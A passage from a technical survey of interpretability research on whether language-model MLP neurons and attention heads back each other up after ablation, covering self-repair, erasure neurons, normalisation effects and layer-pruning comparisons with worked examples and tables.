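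The subsets may overlap in how they promote the bridge. Patching brings in activity from a question whose answer is "Simba", so it can add support for "Simba" as well as remove support for "Scar". Across questions and models, patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. With all 12 neurons patched, restoring one flipping subset would probably leave "Simba" ahead of "Scar" as long as another stayed patched. That would be redundancy, but in support for the answer that the experimenter introduced.

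Part of the effect doesn't depend on the bridge. When Yavuz set the same neurons to their values from a different two-step question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. The neurons are therefore sensitive to wrong content in general, and Yavuz does not claim that they represent only the bridge.

### Could Yavuz's neurons still have backups?

Zeroing a group tests more directly whether the model works without it. For each question, Yavuz selected a separate set of 12 neurons based on the effect of zeroing them. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing these sets changed eight of the 11 answers, for example from "Paris" to "France" and from "Africa" to "Kenya". Any backup in those eight cases was too weak to preserve the answer.

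In the other three cases, the model still gave the Atlantic as the ocean that borders Portugal, Spanish as the language of Spain, and German as Beethoven's native language. Backup might explain these results, but the answers might also have had a large margin over the alternatives, or the search might have missed the most important neurons. Removing a second group along with the first would help distinguish these explanations.

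A neuron group can have a backup outside it even if removing its members together has a smaller effect than the sum of removing them separately. For comparison, Gong and colleagues report in the first version of their preprint that removing the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small separately lowered the margin by a total of 0.19 logits, while removing them together lowered it by only 0.11. These three heads alone would suggest the opposite of backup. The excess damage appears only when an experimenter also removes the eight backup heads.

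Yavuz's groups would not show such an arrangement, because the selection would probably have missed a quiet backup. The measurements could also miss weaker interactions within a group. In the noisiest model, where numerical noise reached 0.5 logits, an interaction of one logit would not have counted.

### A search through 96 slices

The same early version of Gong and colleagues' preprint describes the only search for backups among MLP neurons in these three studies. The later version describes the search as an implementation check, but the early version reports a result. The task was "greater-than", in which a model completes text such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and should choose a year later than 32. MLP layers perform most of the computation in this task.

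Gong and colleagues first looked for backups among attention heads. After they removed the primary heads, the output of the heads they had identified as possible backups was 1.01 times its original size, compared with 1.00 for random heads. Removing these heads too caused almost no further loss. This result would fit self-repair by the MLP layers, which a search over heads cannot detect. Because conditional growth applies to any kind of unit, they also tried it on MLP neurons.

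Gong and colleagues divided the MLP neurons of GPT-2 small into 96 slices of adjacent neurons. If the slices were equal in size, each layer had eight slices of 384 neurons. The primary set consisted of the slices whose removal most lowered the probability of valid years relative to that of invalid years. They ranked the remaining slices by conditional growth, as they had done for heads. They then removed the highest-ranked slices along with the primary set and compared the further loss with that from removing random slices instead.

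The selected slices caused a further loss of 0.176, compared with an average of 0.115 (standard deviation 0.094) for random sets of the same size. That is about 1.5 times as much damage, but the difference is only about two thirds of a standard deviation, so random sets often do as much damage as the selected slices.

Gong and colleagues conclude that the model has little self-repair on this task, in either its heads or its neurons. They attribute this to the task's circuit rather than to the use of slices. The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion.

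One reason is that the neurons within an MLP layer can be reordered, along with their input and output weights, without changing the layer's computation. A slice of adjacent neurons is therefore much like a random eighth of the layer. If a dozen neurons in a layer performed a function and another dozen backed them up, most slices would probably contain some of each. Removing the primary slices would then remove part of the backup too. By contrast, the "an" group has six relevant neurons among 86,016.

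The choice of primary slices is another weakness. Gong and colleagues selected them by their effect in the intact model, but a good backup would hide that effect. Their tests on heads in the same version show how much this choice can matter. Conditional growth identified the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 when it started from the three documented name movers, 0.31 when it started from the three heads with the largest effects on the output, and 0.46 when it started from three heads chosen by a gradient method. The last two scores are below chance. The search through slices relied on a similar starting point and had no documented primary group to use instead.

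So the null result is only weak evidence about whether small groups of MLP neurons back each other up. Gong and colleagues call the test preliminary and write that a convincing one would need a function that depends on MLP layers and has documented redundancy. The "an" group comes close to meeting both conditions. An experimenter could remove its layer-14 neuron and check whether conditional growth ranks the layer-5 neuron above the others.

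### Did any surviving neuron change its output?

None of the three studies reports whether the surviving MLP neurons changed their activations after a removal. Shilov and colleagues measured the next-token distribution, Yavuz measured logits and generated answers, and Gong and colleagues measured probabilities for the slices. They also recorded changes in attention-head outputs on the greater-than task, but gave no equivalent figure for neurons. These results therefore cannot establish recruitment, even where the losses resemble those expected from a backup.

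An experimenter could make the missing measurement for the "an" group simply by zeroing the layer-5 neuron and recording the activations of the group's four later neurons, in layers 8, 12, 13 and 14. If the activations stayed the same, the later neurons would be contributing in parallel. If they changed to favour vowel words more strongly, freezing them at their original values would show how much the change helped. The later neurons could also become less active, because they may depend on what earlier ones write. In that case, the group would be withstanding the loss despite the drop in their activity.

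It would be best to make this measurement in the otherwise intact model. The 64-subset test switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, which may itself have changed how the later members of the group behave. Running the full model would also let neurons outside the group respond. Ahmad and colleagues measured such responses in their true-or-false task, where some of the downstream units that changed after an intervention on other neurons were MLP neurons.

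## How do later MLP neurons compensate for a removed component?

The three neuron-group studies did not record how the surviving neurons responded to a removal, but other experiments have. Most of these removed an attention head or a whole attention layer and examined the later MLP layers, and one altered individual MLP neurons. Much of the compensation they found in MLP layers comes from neurons that had been working against the prediction and do so less once the component they were counteracting is gone. This can look as if other neurons have taken over the lost function, even though none has started to perform it.

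### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster whose heads grew back. They gave a 32-layer Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top token in two ways. The direct effect, a measure like the one used earlier for the name movers, is what the layer itself contributes to that logit, not counting its influence through later layers. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond.

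For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

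A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows why the total effect can't distinguish erasure from self-repair. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component to be removed and $f$ is everything that responds to it. The value of $x$ is $u$ when intact and 0 when removed. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed, so $y$ is always $u$. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, even though $x$ never influenced the output under erasure and was replaced under self-repair.

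To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. For ablations in the middle of the model, the response made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also close to proportional to the removed attention layer's direct effect, and at layer 23 a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Attention layers produced much of the response to early ablations, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less of the logit than they normally do.

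DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout isn't needed for a later attention layer to learn to compensate for an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components, which would reward robustness.

### Which neurons stop erasing?

An MLP layer's direct effect is the sum of thousands of neurons' effects, so measurements of whole layers don't show which neurons respond. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda studied individual neurons in the last MLP layer after removing one attention head. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

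In several model families, many later heads showed self-repair on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

One of their tests removed head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They took the tokens for which this MLP layer compensated most and, for each one, found the neuron that compensated most. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and did so less after the removal. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed that these neurons were lowering it.

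In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the top few neurons could often account for most of the layer's compensation. In over 40% of the cases tested, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. About 40% of the layer's neurons also changed slightly, but in directions that largely cancelled out. Picking the neurons with the largest increases also favours those that started out low, which may exaggerate how typical erasure is.

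The neurons that compensate differ from token to token, so they don't form a fixed backup group. Even the most frequent neuron was among the top ten on only 16% of the tokens where the loss of head 10.11 was repaired most. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction. The two neurons that lower the probability of "fraction" in Llama-3.1-8B would be candidates for this role, though nobody has reported testing them for it.

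### Normalisation as a source of repair

The logit can also recover when every later head and neuron stays frozen, because removing a component changes the divisor in the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the intact divisor and $S'$ the divisor after the removal. If the correct token's logit was $\ell$ and the total direct effect of all components changes by $\Delta D$, measured with the old divisor, then

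$$\ell' = \frac{S}{S'}(\ell + \Delta D), \qquad \ell' - \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

The first term in the second equation is the boost to the existing logit. It can be large even if the divisor changes only slightly, because a token's whole logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the next most likely token has a logit of 7. A head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later erasure neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Neither affects the other token's logit. Removing the head also shrinks the divisor, which increases every remaining contribution by 2%.

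| Stage | Correct token | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Head removed, nothing responds | 9.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| Erasure neuron stops subtracting | 9.40 | 7.00 | 2.40 |
| Divisor shrinks as well | 9.59 | 7.14 | 2.45 |

The correct token's logit falls by 0.41 instead of 1, so the repair is 0.59, with 0.40 from the neuron and 0.19 from normalisation. But normalisation also raises the rival's logit, so it restores only 0.05 of the margin, compared with 0.40 from the neuron. Measuring a single logit can therefore overstate how much normalisation matters to the choice between two close candidates.

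Like component E in the earlier freezing example, the neuron is not a backup. The head's net contribution was only 0.6, and removing it causes a loss of 0.6 before normalisation. The neuron appears to repair the loss only when that loss is compared with the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda found that the normalisation divisor usually shrinks when a head is ablated. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In another test, zeroing a head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. The model runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no component came after the head, and only normalisation could have caused the rise.

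Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They averaged only over the tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. They also limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%, because extreme ratios otherwise dominated the average. An average of 30% could mean partial repair on every token, or complete repair on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

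Freezing LayerNorm's divisors gives a more direct test. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers kept most of their conditional growth. Also freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts barely changed how well the method identified them. Gong and colleagues don't report a similar test for MLP neurons.

### A response that was there before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues propose a single explanation for compensation, which is that removing a component also removes the opposition to it that already existed in the intact model. They altered individual MLP neurons and measured how later neurons responded, which the earlier studies did not do.

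Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judged whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the logit margin between the words for the correct and incorrect verdicts. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two "core" MLP neurons with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of this margin. These neurons correspond to a very small primary group.

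Ahmad and colleagues then varied the strength of the core signal instead of only removing it. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Any value $v$ written into the neuron corresponds to a dose $\lambda$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. At $\lambda = 0$, the neuron has the same value for both statements, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At $\lambda = -1$, it has the value it would normally have for the other statement in the pair.

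Zeroing a neuron doesn't generally set its dose $\lambda$ to zero. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to 0 on the true statement gives $\lambda = -2$, which is a stronger "false" signal than the false statement produces. On the false statement, zeroing gives $\lambda = +2$, which doubles the normal signal. Two experiments that both "remove" a neuron can therefore cause opposite responses in the same later unit.

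To measure a later unit's contribution $E$ at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had set the core neurons to the mirror-image dose. $E$ is the resulting fall in the margin. A positive value means that the unit supports the correct verdict, and a negative value means that it opposes it. The proposed law is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

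where $\text{own}$ is the unit's contribution from sources other than the core and $\gamma$ is how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through this unit. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

Neuron 7,088 in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes the word "wrong", shows how a counterweight can look like repair. Its contribution to the correct verdict, summed over true and false statements, was −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 when the core neurons had their partner's values. A line through these points gives −0.5 at $\lambda = 0$, so removing the core's signal would raise the contribution by 1.6. An ordinary ablation study would count this as compensation, but the contribution would still be slightly negative, so the neuron would not be a backup.

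The neuron's support at $\lambda = -1$ doesn't make it a backup either. At that dose the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes the core pushes towards the right one. The Llama and Qwen neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature also have negative contributions at $\lambda = 0$ by the same calculation. Between the intact dose and $\lambda = -1$, the Llama neuron's contribution changed by 0.14 and the Qwen neuron's by 4.7.

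### How well does the law fit?

Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of 81 units as following the law, of which 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold after correction for multiple tests. The units included MLP neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and directions that combine many weights of an MLP layer or head. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other neurons.

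The figure of 68 counts slopes reliably different from zero, whether or not the responses are straight lines. To test for straightness, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each unit's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range of a unit's response, and the predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The responses flattened at doses beyond −1, so they claim the law only for the natural range.

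The weights provide some evidence that the slope exists before any intervention. Slopes tended to be larger where the core neuron's output vector was closely aligned with the later unit's input weights (rank correlation 0.73). But alignment predicted the unit's effect in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

The weights determine every response in advance, including that of a backup that has never been active. Ahmad and colleagues make the more specific claim that the later unit already responds to small changes around the intact state, which a dormant group would not do.

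Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, so it played little part in this task. That figure isn't directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting it usually does.

In the three models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the later units more than the two separate changes did combined. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the difference to the unchanged neuron, which still carries part of the signal when only one is changed. Tests on single neurons may therefore understate how strongly later units respond to the loss of a group.

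### What would a dormant group do?

As in the earlier toy example, partial removals can distinguish a gradual backup from one that switches on. The table adds a third hypothetical group, which performs erasure. Each group makes up for 0.4 when the primary signal is fully removed.

| Share of signal removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure group | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
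| Gradual backup | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Completely removing the primary component produces the same repair in all three cases. Removing it halfway identifies the dormant group, but the erasure group and the gradual backup both respond linearly. These two differ in what they contribute to the intact model. Removing the erasure group would improve the intact model's prediction, but would do nothing once the primary signal is gone. Removing the gradual backup would have no effect on the intact model, but would hurt the prediction once the primary signal is gone.

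The backup name movers' near-linear response is evidence that the eight heads don't all share a single switching point, but each head could still have its own. The response also doesn't make these heads erasers, because as a group they already made a positive direct contribution to the right name.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-mover task and found that seven of the ten heads they could influence followed the law, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of an existing opposition. But their definition of a counterweight also covers gradual backups. A head that contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.2 without the signal has $\text{own} = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.1$, so it counts as a counterweight even though it supports the answer in both conditions.

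Measuring contributions with $E$ can also hide the point at which a neuron switches on. For example, a neuron that promotes "true" might have the output $\max(0, -s)$, where the core signal $s$ is 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones. As the signal on a true statement weakens, the neuron stays inactive until the signal reverses. But $E$ compares this output with the output on the partner statement, which has the opposite signal, so $E$ can change even while the neuron is inactive on the true statement.

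| Dose $\lambda$ | 1 | ½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the true statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output on its false partner | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each unit of output has the same effect on the margin, $E$ is exactly $-\lambda$. The contribution is a perfectly straight line even though the neuron's output bends sharply. A plot of the neuron's activation on true statements alone would show the bend.

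The exceptions could include a different kind of backup: a unit that becomes active only when the core gives no clear signal in either direction. Such a unit would contribute at a dose of 0 but not at 1 or −1, so its best-fitting line would have a slope of zero. Nothing suggests that any of the seven units with near-zero slopes behaves this way, but a test for non-zero slopes would not detect such a unit.

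The law describes the measured contributions well, and the featured neurons are better called erasers than backups. But it doesn't show that every compensating neuron responds gradually. Reducing the signal very slightly, or raising it above its normal level, would be more informative than removing it completely. An eraser should oppose a stronger signal more strongly, whereas a dormant backup should not react. Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues tested signals above the normal level.

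### Can a neuron register one particular loss?

Both accounts require a later neuron to be sensitive to the component that was removed. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, examined how many earlier components a neuron's activation depends on. (FFN stands for feed-forward network.) Before its nonlinear function, a neuron in a plain MLP has the input

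$$z = \frac{\sum_s c_s \langle w, u_s \rangle}{Z} + b$$

where $c_s$ is the activation of earlier component $s$, $u_s$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, $w$ is the later neuron's input weights and $Z$ is the normalisation divisor. Removing component $s$ directly changes $z$ by $-c_s\langle w, u_s\rangle / Z$ if the divisor stays fixed. Only components whose output vectors align with $w$, positively or negatively, have much effect.

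The sign of this term distinguishes erasure from recruitment. An erasure neuron receives positive input from the component it opposes, so it becomes less active when that component is removed. A backup that becomes more active must have been inhibited, either by negative input from the primary group or by an intermediate component that the primary group activates. If the inhibition is strong enough to keep the backup inactive, a small reduction may not activate it, which would produce the threshold in the dormant case. Gated MLPs are harder to analyse because removing the component can change both of the projections that the neuron multiplies.

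Knittel and Pfister ranked earlier neurons and attention channels by how much their contributions to $z$ varied across ordinary text. They kept the top few percent, replaced the rest with their averages, and checked whether the later neuron still responded to the same tokens. Their tests covered all MLP neurons in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they kept 5% of the inputs, the reconstructed values separated active from inactive cases with a ROC-AUC above 0.9 in most layers. When they kept a random 25% instead, the ROC-AUC in each model's middle layer fell to between 0.7 and 0.86.

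A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention channels as inputs, so even 5% is roughly 2,150. Fewer matter at once because most are inactive. Knittel and Pfister estimate that if a neuron depends on 10% of earlier neurons and 5% of those are active, only 0.5% contribute meaningfully, which would be about 170 earlier neurons in GPT-2 small. A single strongly aligned neuron could stand out among a few hundred active inputs. The relevant inputs also came disproportionately from the layers just before the neuron, so the layers just after a removed group are a sensible place to look for a direct response.

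Their method could miss the inputs that matter most for a rare function, because it ranks components by variance over all text. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to $z$ on one token in a thousand and another adds or subtracts 0.2 on every token. The first has a variance of about 0.009 and the second 0.04, so the second ranks higher even though the first has 15 times the effect when it is active. The six "an" neurons could have this problem if they are active only around that word, and the resulting error would barely change an average over ordinary text.

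The results also show only that the selected inputs are enough to reproduce a neuron's activation. If several inputs carry the same information, losing one may barely change the neuron's activation, and then the neuron would neither stop erasing nor become a backup. Knittel and Pfister kept the divisor at its intact value and did not remove a specific group to see which later neurons changed. Their findings make a targeted response plausible, but the evidence that later MLP neurons respond to the loss of particular neurons still comes from the true-or-false task.

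## Are neuron groups more or less redundant than attention heads?

No published experiment seems to have compared neuron groups with attention heads on equal terms. Most of the relevant evidence comes from shrinking models by deleting parts of them, and much of it concerns whole layers. In models that generate text, removing attention layers usually hurts performance less than removing MLP layers. But a model can work well without a component either because something else does the same work or because the component did very little.

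### What would make the comparison fair?

The neuron groups and attention heads being compared should be similar in size. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head uses 64. A head has four 768 × 64 weight matrices (query, key, value and output), while a neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. The table leaves out the bias terms, which are small.

| Unit in GPT-2 small | Parameters | Independent directions it can write in | Number in the model |
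|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1,536 | 1 | 36,864 |
| Attention head | 196,608 | 64 | 144 |
| Slice of 384 neurons | 589,824 | up to 384 | 96 |
| Attention layer | 2,359,296 | up to 768 | 12 |
| MLP layer | 4,718,592 | up to 768 | 12 |

One head therefore has as many parameters as 128 neurons, but it can write in only as many directions as 64 neurons can. If the slices in Gong and colleagues' search were equal in size, each was three times the size of a head. Groups with a known function can be much smaller. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have 73,728 parameters in total, about an eighteenth as many as one of that model's heads.

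Parameter count doesn't determine influence, so an experimenter might instead match neuron groups with attention heads by how much damage removing each one alone does. This creates a bias, because removing a group with good backups does little damage, so the group would be paired with a head that is simply weak. Matching by output size avoids that problem, although two outputs of equal size can differ in how much they affect the answer.

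The prompts and the measure should also be the same, and both units should have a known function. A comparison of the best-studied cases meets none of these conditions. Removing the three name movers reduces GPT-2 small's margin by about a tenth, whereas removing the six "an" neurons usually changes Llama-3.1-8B's prediction. That makes heads look better protected, but part of the difference comes from how researchers grouped the units. Shilov and colleagues' method puts neurons that cover for one another into a single group, while Wang and colleagues listed the name movers and their backups separately. Removing all eleven heads as one group would raise the loss to about half the margin.

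### Heads and MLPs under one measure

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, removed attention heads and MLP layers from the same small models and measured the lost accuracy in the same way for both. The models had four layers with four heads each, and Ye trained them from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked the 20 components (16 heads and four MLP layers) by gradient size and by how much accuracy the model lost without each one. Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient size than by lost accuracy.

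In the sorting models, removing one bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye counts 35 bloat heads across ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model, so the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum. The ratio would be lower if some MLP layers were bloats too. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from one component instead of the sum.

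The results also varied widely between models. In one, the bloats lowered accuracy by 9 points each on average but by only 14 points together, less than twice that average. Accuracy is also a coarse measure here. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was right, so small losses that simply add up could cross a threshold together.

Ye takes the excess damage as evidence that the bloats compensate for one another. Of the 35 bloat heads, 21 were in the second layer. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other's removal, so any redundancy among those 21 must be parallel. Ye's counts by layer cover only heads, so they don't show whether MLP layers were more or less redundant. The units also differed in size, since each MLP layer had as many parameters as eight heads.

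Gong and colleagues applied conditional growth to heads and neurons in GPT-2 small. In the first version of their preprint, removing the primary induction heads lowered the log-probability of the correct tokens by 0.27. Also removing the heads with the highest growth increased the drop to 8.5, compared with 0.81 for random heads. The additional drop was about 15 times as large for the high-growth heads as for the random ones. For the MLP slices on the greater-than task, the corresponding ratio was only 1.5.

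This is the closest existing comparison, but it doesn't show that neurons are less redundant than attention heads. The tasks and measures differed, the primary slices may have been a poor choice, and induction heads that always contribute would raise the first ratio even though they aren't backups.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also applies one measure to heads, MLP layers and individual MLP neurons. However, it compares methods of ranking components by importance, and a good ranking doesn't show whether one component can compensate for the loss of another.

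### Removing whole layers

The most consistent difference between attention and MLPs is that removing attention layers lowers performance less than removing MLP layers. In *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), removing half of the attention layers from Llama-2-70B lowered performance by only 2.4%, while removing MLP layers hurt it more. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models. Removing a third of the attention layers from the 13B model lowered its average performance by 1.8%, and removing MLP layers lowered it much more.

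These comparisons match the number of layers but not their size. An MLP layer in Llama-2-70B has nearly five times as many parameters as an attention layer, so half of the model's 80 attention layers have only about as many parameters as nine MLP layers. The mismatch is larger in *ElastiFormer* (2024), which reports that skipping random MLP layers degraded Gemma-2-2B faster than skipping random heads. One MLP layer in that model has about as many parameters as 36 heads.

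The way researchers choose layers matters too. The method in *What Matters in Transformers?* selects layers whose input and output are very similar. *GatePrune* (2025) gives the importance of an attention layer as

$$1 - \cos(x,\, x + a)$$

averaged over tokens, where $x$ is the residual stream before the layer and $a$ is what the layer adds. The score for an MLP layer has the same form. If $a$ is at right angles to $x$ and a tenth as long, the importance is only 0.005. If it is as long as $x$, the importance is 0.29. In many middle and late layers, attention scores far below the MLP.

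A low score therefore often means that the layer adds little, not that another layer duplicates its work. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He et al., 2026) attributes the redundancy of attention layers to small outputs, sparse attention patterns and token representations that have become too similar. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies removable heads by how strongly they attend to the first token. Such heads may be idle, but a backup that stays inactive until its primary group is removed could look the same.

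In one experiment, *ShortGPT* (2024) measured the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after removing attention, the MLP, or both from the last layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
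| MLP | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Converted to nats, the natural-log unit of loss, the increase in loss from removing attention is 0.007 per token when the MLP is present and 0.079 when it is absent, about 12 times as much. The attention layer comes before the MLP, so attention can't have changed its output in response to the MLP's removal. Either the two partly duplicate each other, or the MLP compensates for missing attention, or the final normalisation changes how much attention's output counts. The experiment used only 100 text samples, but removing components together in this way is more informative about redundancy than measuring the loss from removing each one separately.

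### When MLP layers are easier to remove

Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, found the opposite pattern in models adapted for search. These models turn each document or query into a single vector, and a search engine finds documents whose vectors are close to the query's. Lei and colleagues removed the layers that changed the stream least and scored the search results on 13 datasets (higher is better). The middle column of scores is for E5-Mistral, a finished retriever that they did not retrain. For the last column, they removed layers from Mistral-7B and then trained the remaining layers for search.

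| Layers removed | Parameters left | E5-Mistral, no retraining | Mistral-7B, trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 billion | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention | 6.8 billion | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 8 MLP | 5.7 billion | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 attention | 6.4 billion | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 MLP | 4.3 billion | 24.7 | 55.3 |

Removing 16 MLP layers from a retriever without retraining did less damage than removing 16 attention layers, even though the MLP layers had four times as many parameters. Lei and colleagues think attention matters more here because a retriever has to gather information from the entire text, while a generative model can often predict the next token from nearby words.

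Training after the removal nearly eliminated the losses, but this isn't evidence of backups, because the remaining layers could have learned to do the removed layers' work during that training. Lei and colleagues also got better results by removing some MLP layers and some of the neurons in the others than by removing layers alone, even though the first approach left a slightly smaller model. How well a model tolerates losing whole MLP layers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it tolerates losing neuron groups within them.

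Other results suggest that comparisons should also match model size and layer depth. *DeltaLLM* (2025) repeated the layer-removal method on Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.2 and found larger losses than the original study did in a 70-billion-parameter model. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reported that removing the first attention layer from two larger GPT-2 models did far more damage than removing a later one.

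*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) points out that removing MLP layers before training changes the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the number of nonlinear steps all at once. Models trained without MLP layers had a loss 0.47 nats higher than models of the same depth with them, or about 1.6 times the perplexity. This measures how useful MLP layers are to a model in training, not whether a finished model has backups for them.

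### How many heads can a model lose?

Gong and colleagues also tested how well four models tolerate losing heads, using perplexity on Wikipedia text. They ranked heads in six ways and removed the lowest-ranked first. The two simplest baselines ranked heads randomly or by the size of their output. Wanda combines the size of weights with the size of their inputs, and Taylor uses gradients. The last two methods used Fisher energy, measured either once in the intact model or again after every removal. This table shows the perplexity after they removed half the heads.

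| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 774 million | 1.4 billion | 7 billion |
| Intact model | 47.9 | 29.6 | 21.9 | 16.2 |
| Random | 373 | 117 | 491 | 7,544 |
| Output size | 247 | 77 | 178 | 65,157 |
| Wanda | 337 | 210 | 356 | 79,750 |
| Taylor | 201 | 45 | 41 | not run |
| Energy, measured once | 113 | 44 | 38 | 91 |
| Energy, measured repeatedly | 81 | 37 | 35 | 54 |

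The number of heads a model can lose depends greatly on the order in which they are removed. Repeated measurement helped in all four models at this level. This could be because some heads become important only after others are removed, though other interactions between heads could have the same effect. With 70% of the heads removed from Pythia-1.4B, however, measuring repeatedly gave a higher perplexity (73) than measuring once (66).

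Gong and colleagues did not prune MLP neurons in the same way. Half of GPT-2 small's attention heads have as many parameters as a quarter of its MLP neurons (9,216). Removing that many neurons by the same rule, on the same text, would provide the missing comparison, at least for general language modelling.

### A few critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that models can fail completely after losing a handful of units. In each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the highest-ranked units one by one until the perplexity on a 30-token text had risen at least tenfold. They also report results on a larger set of Wikipedia text.

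| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 × 10⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

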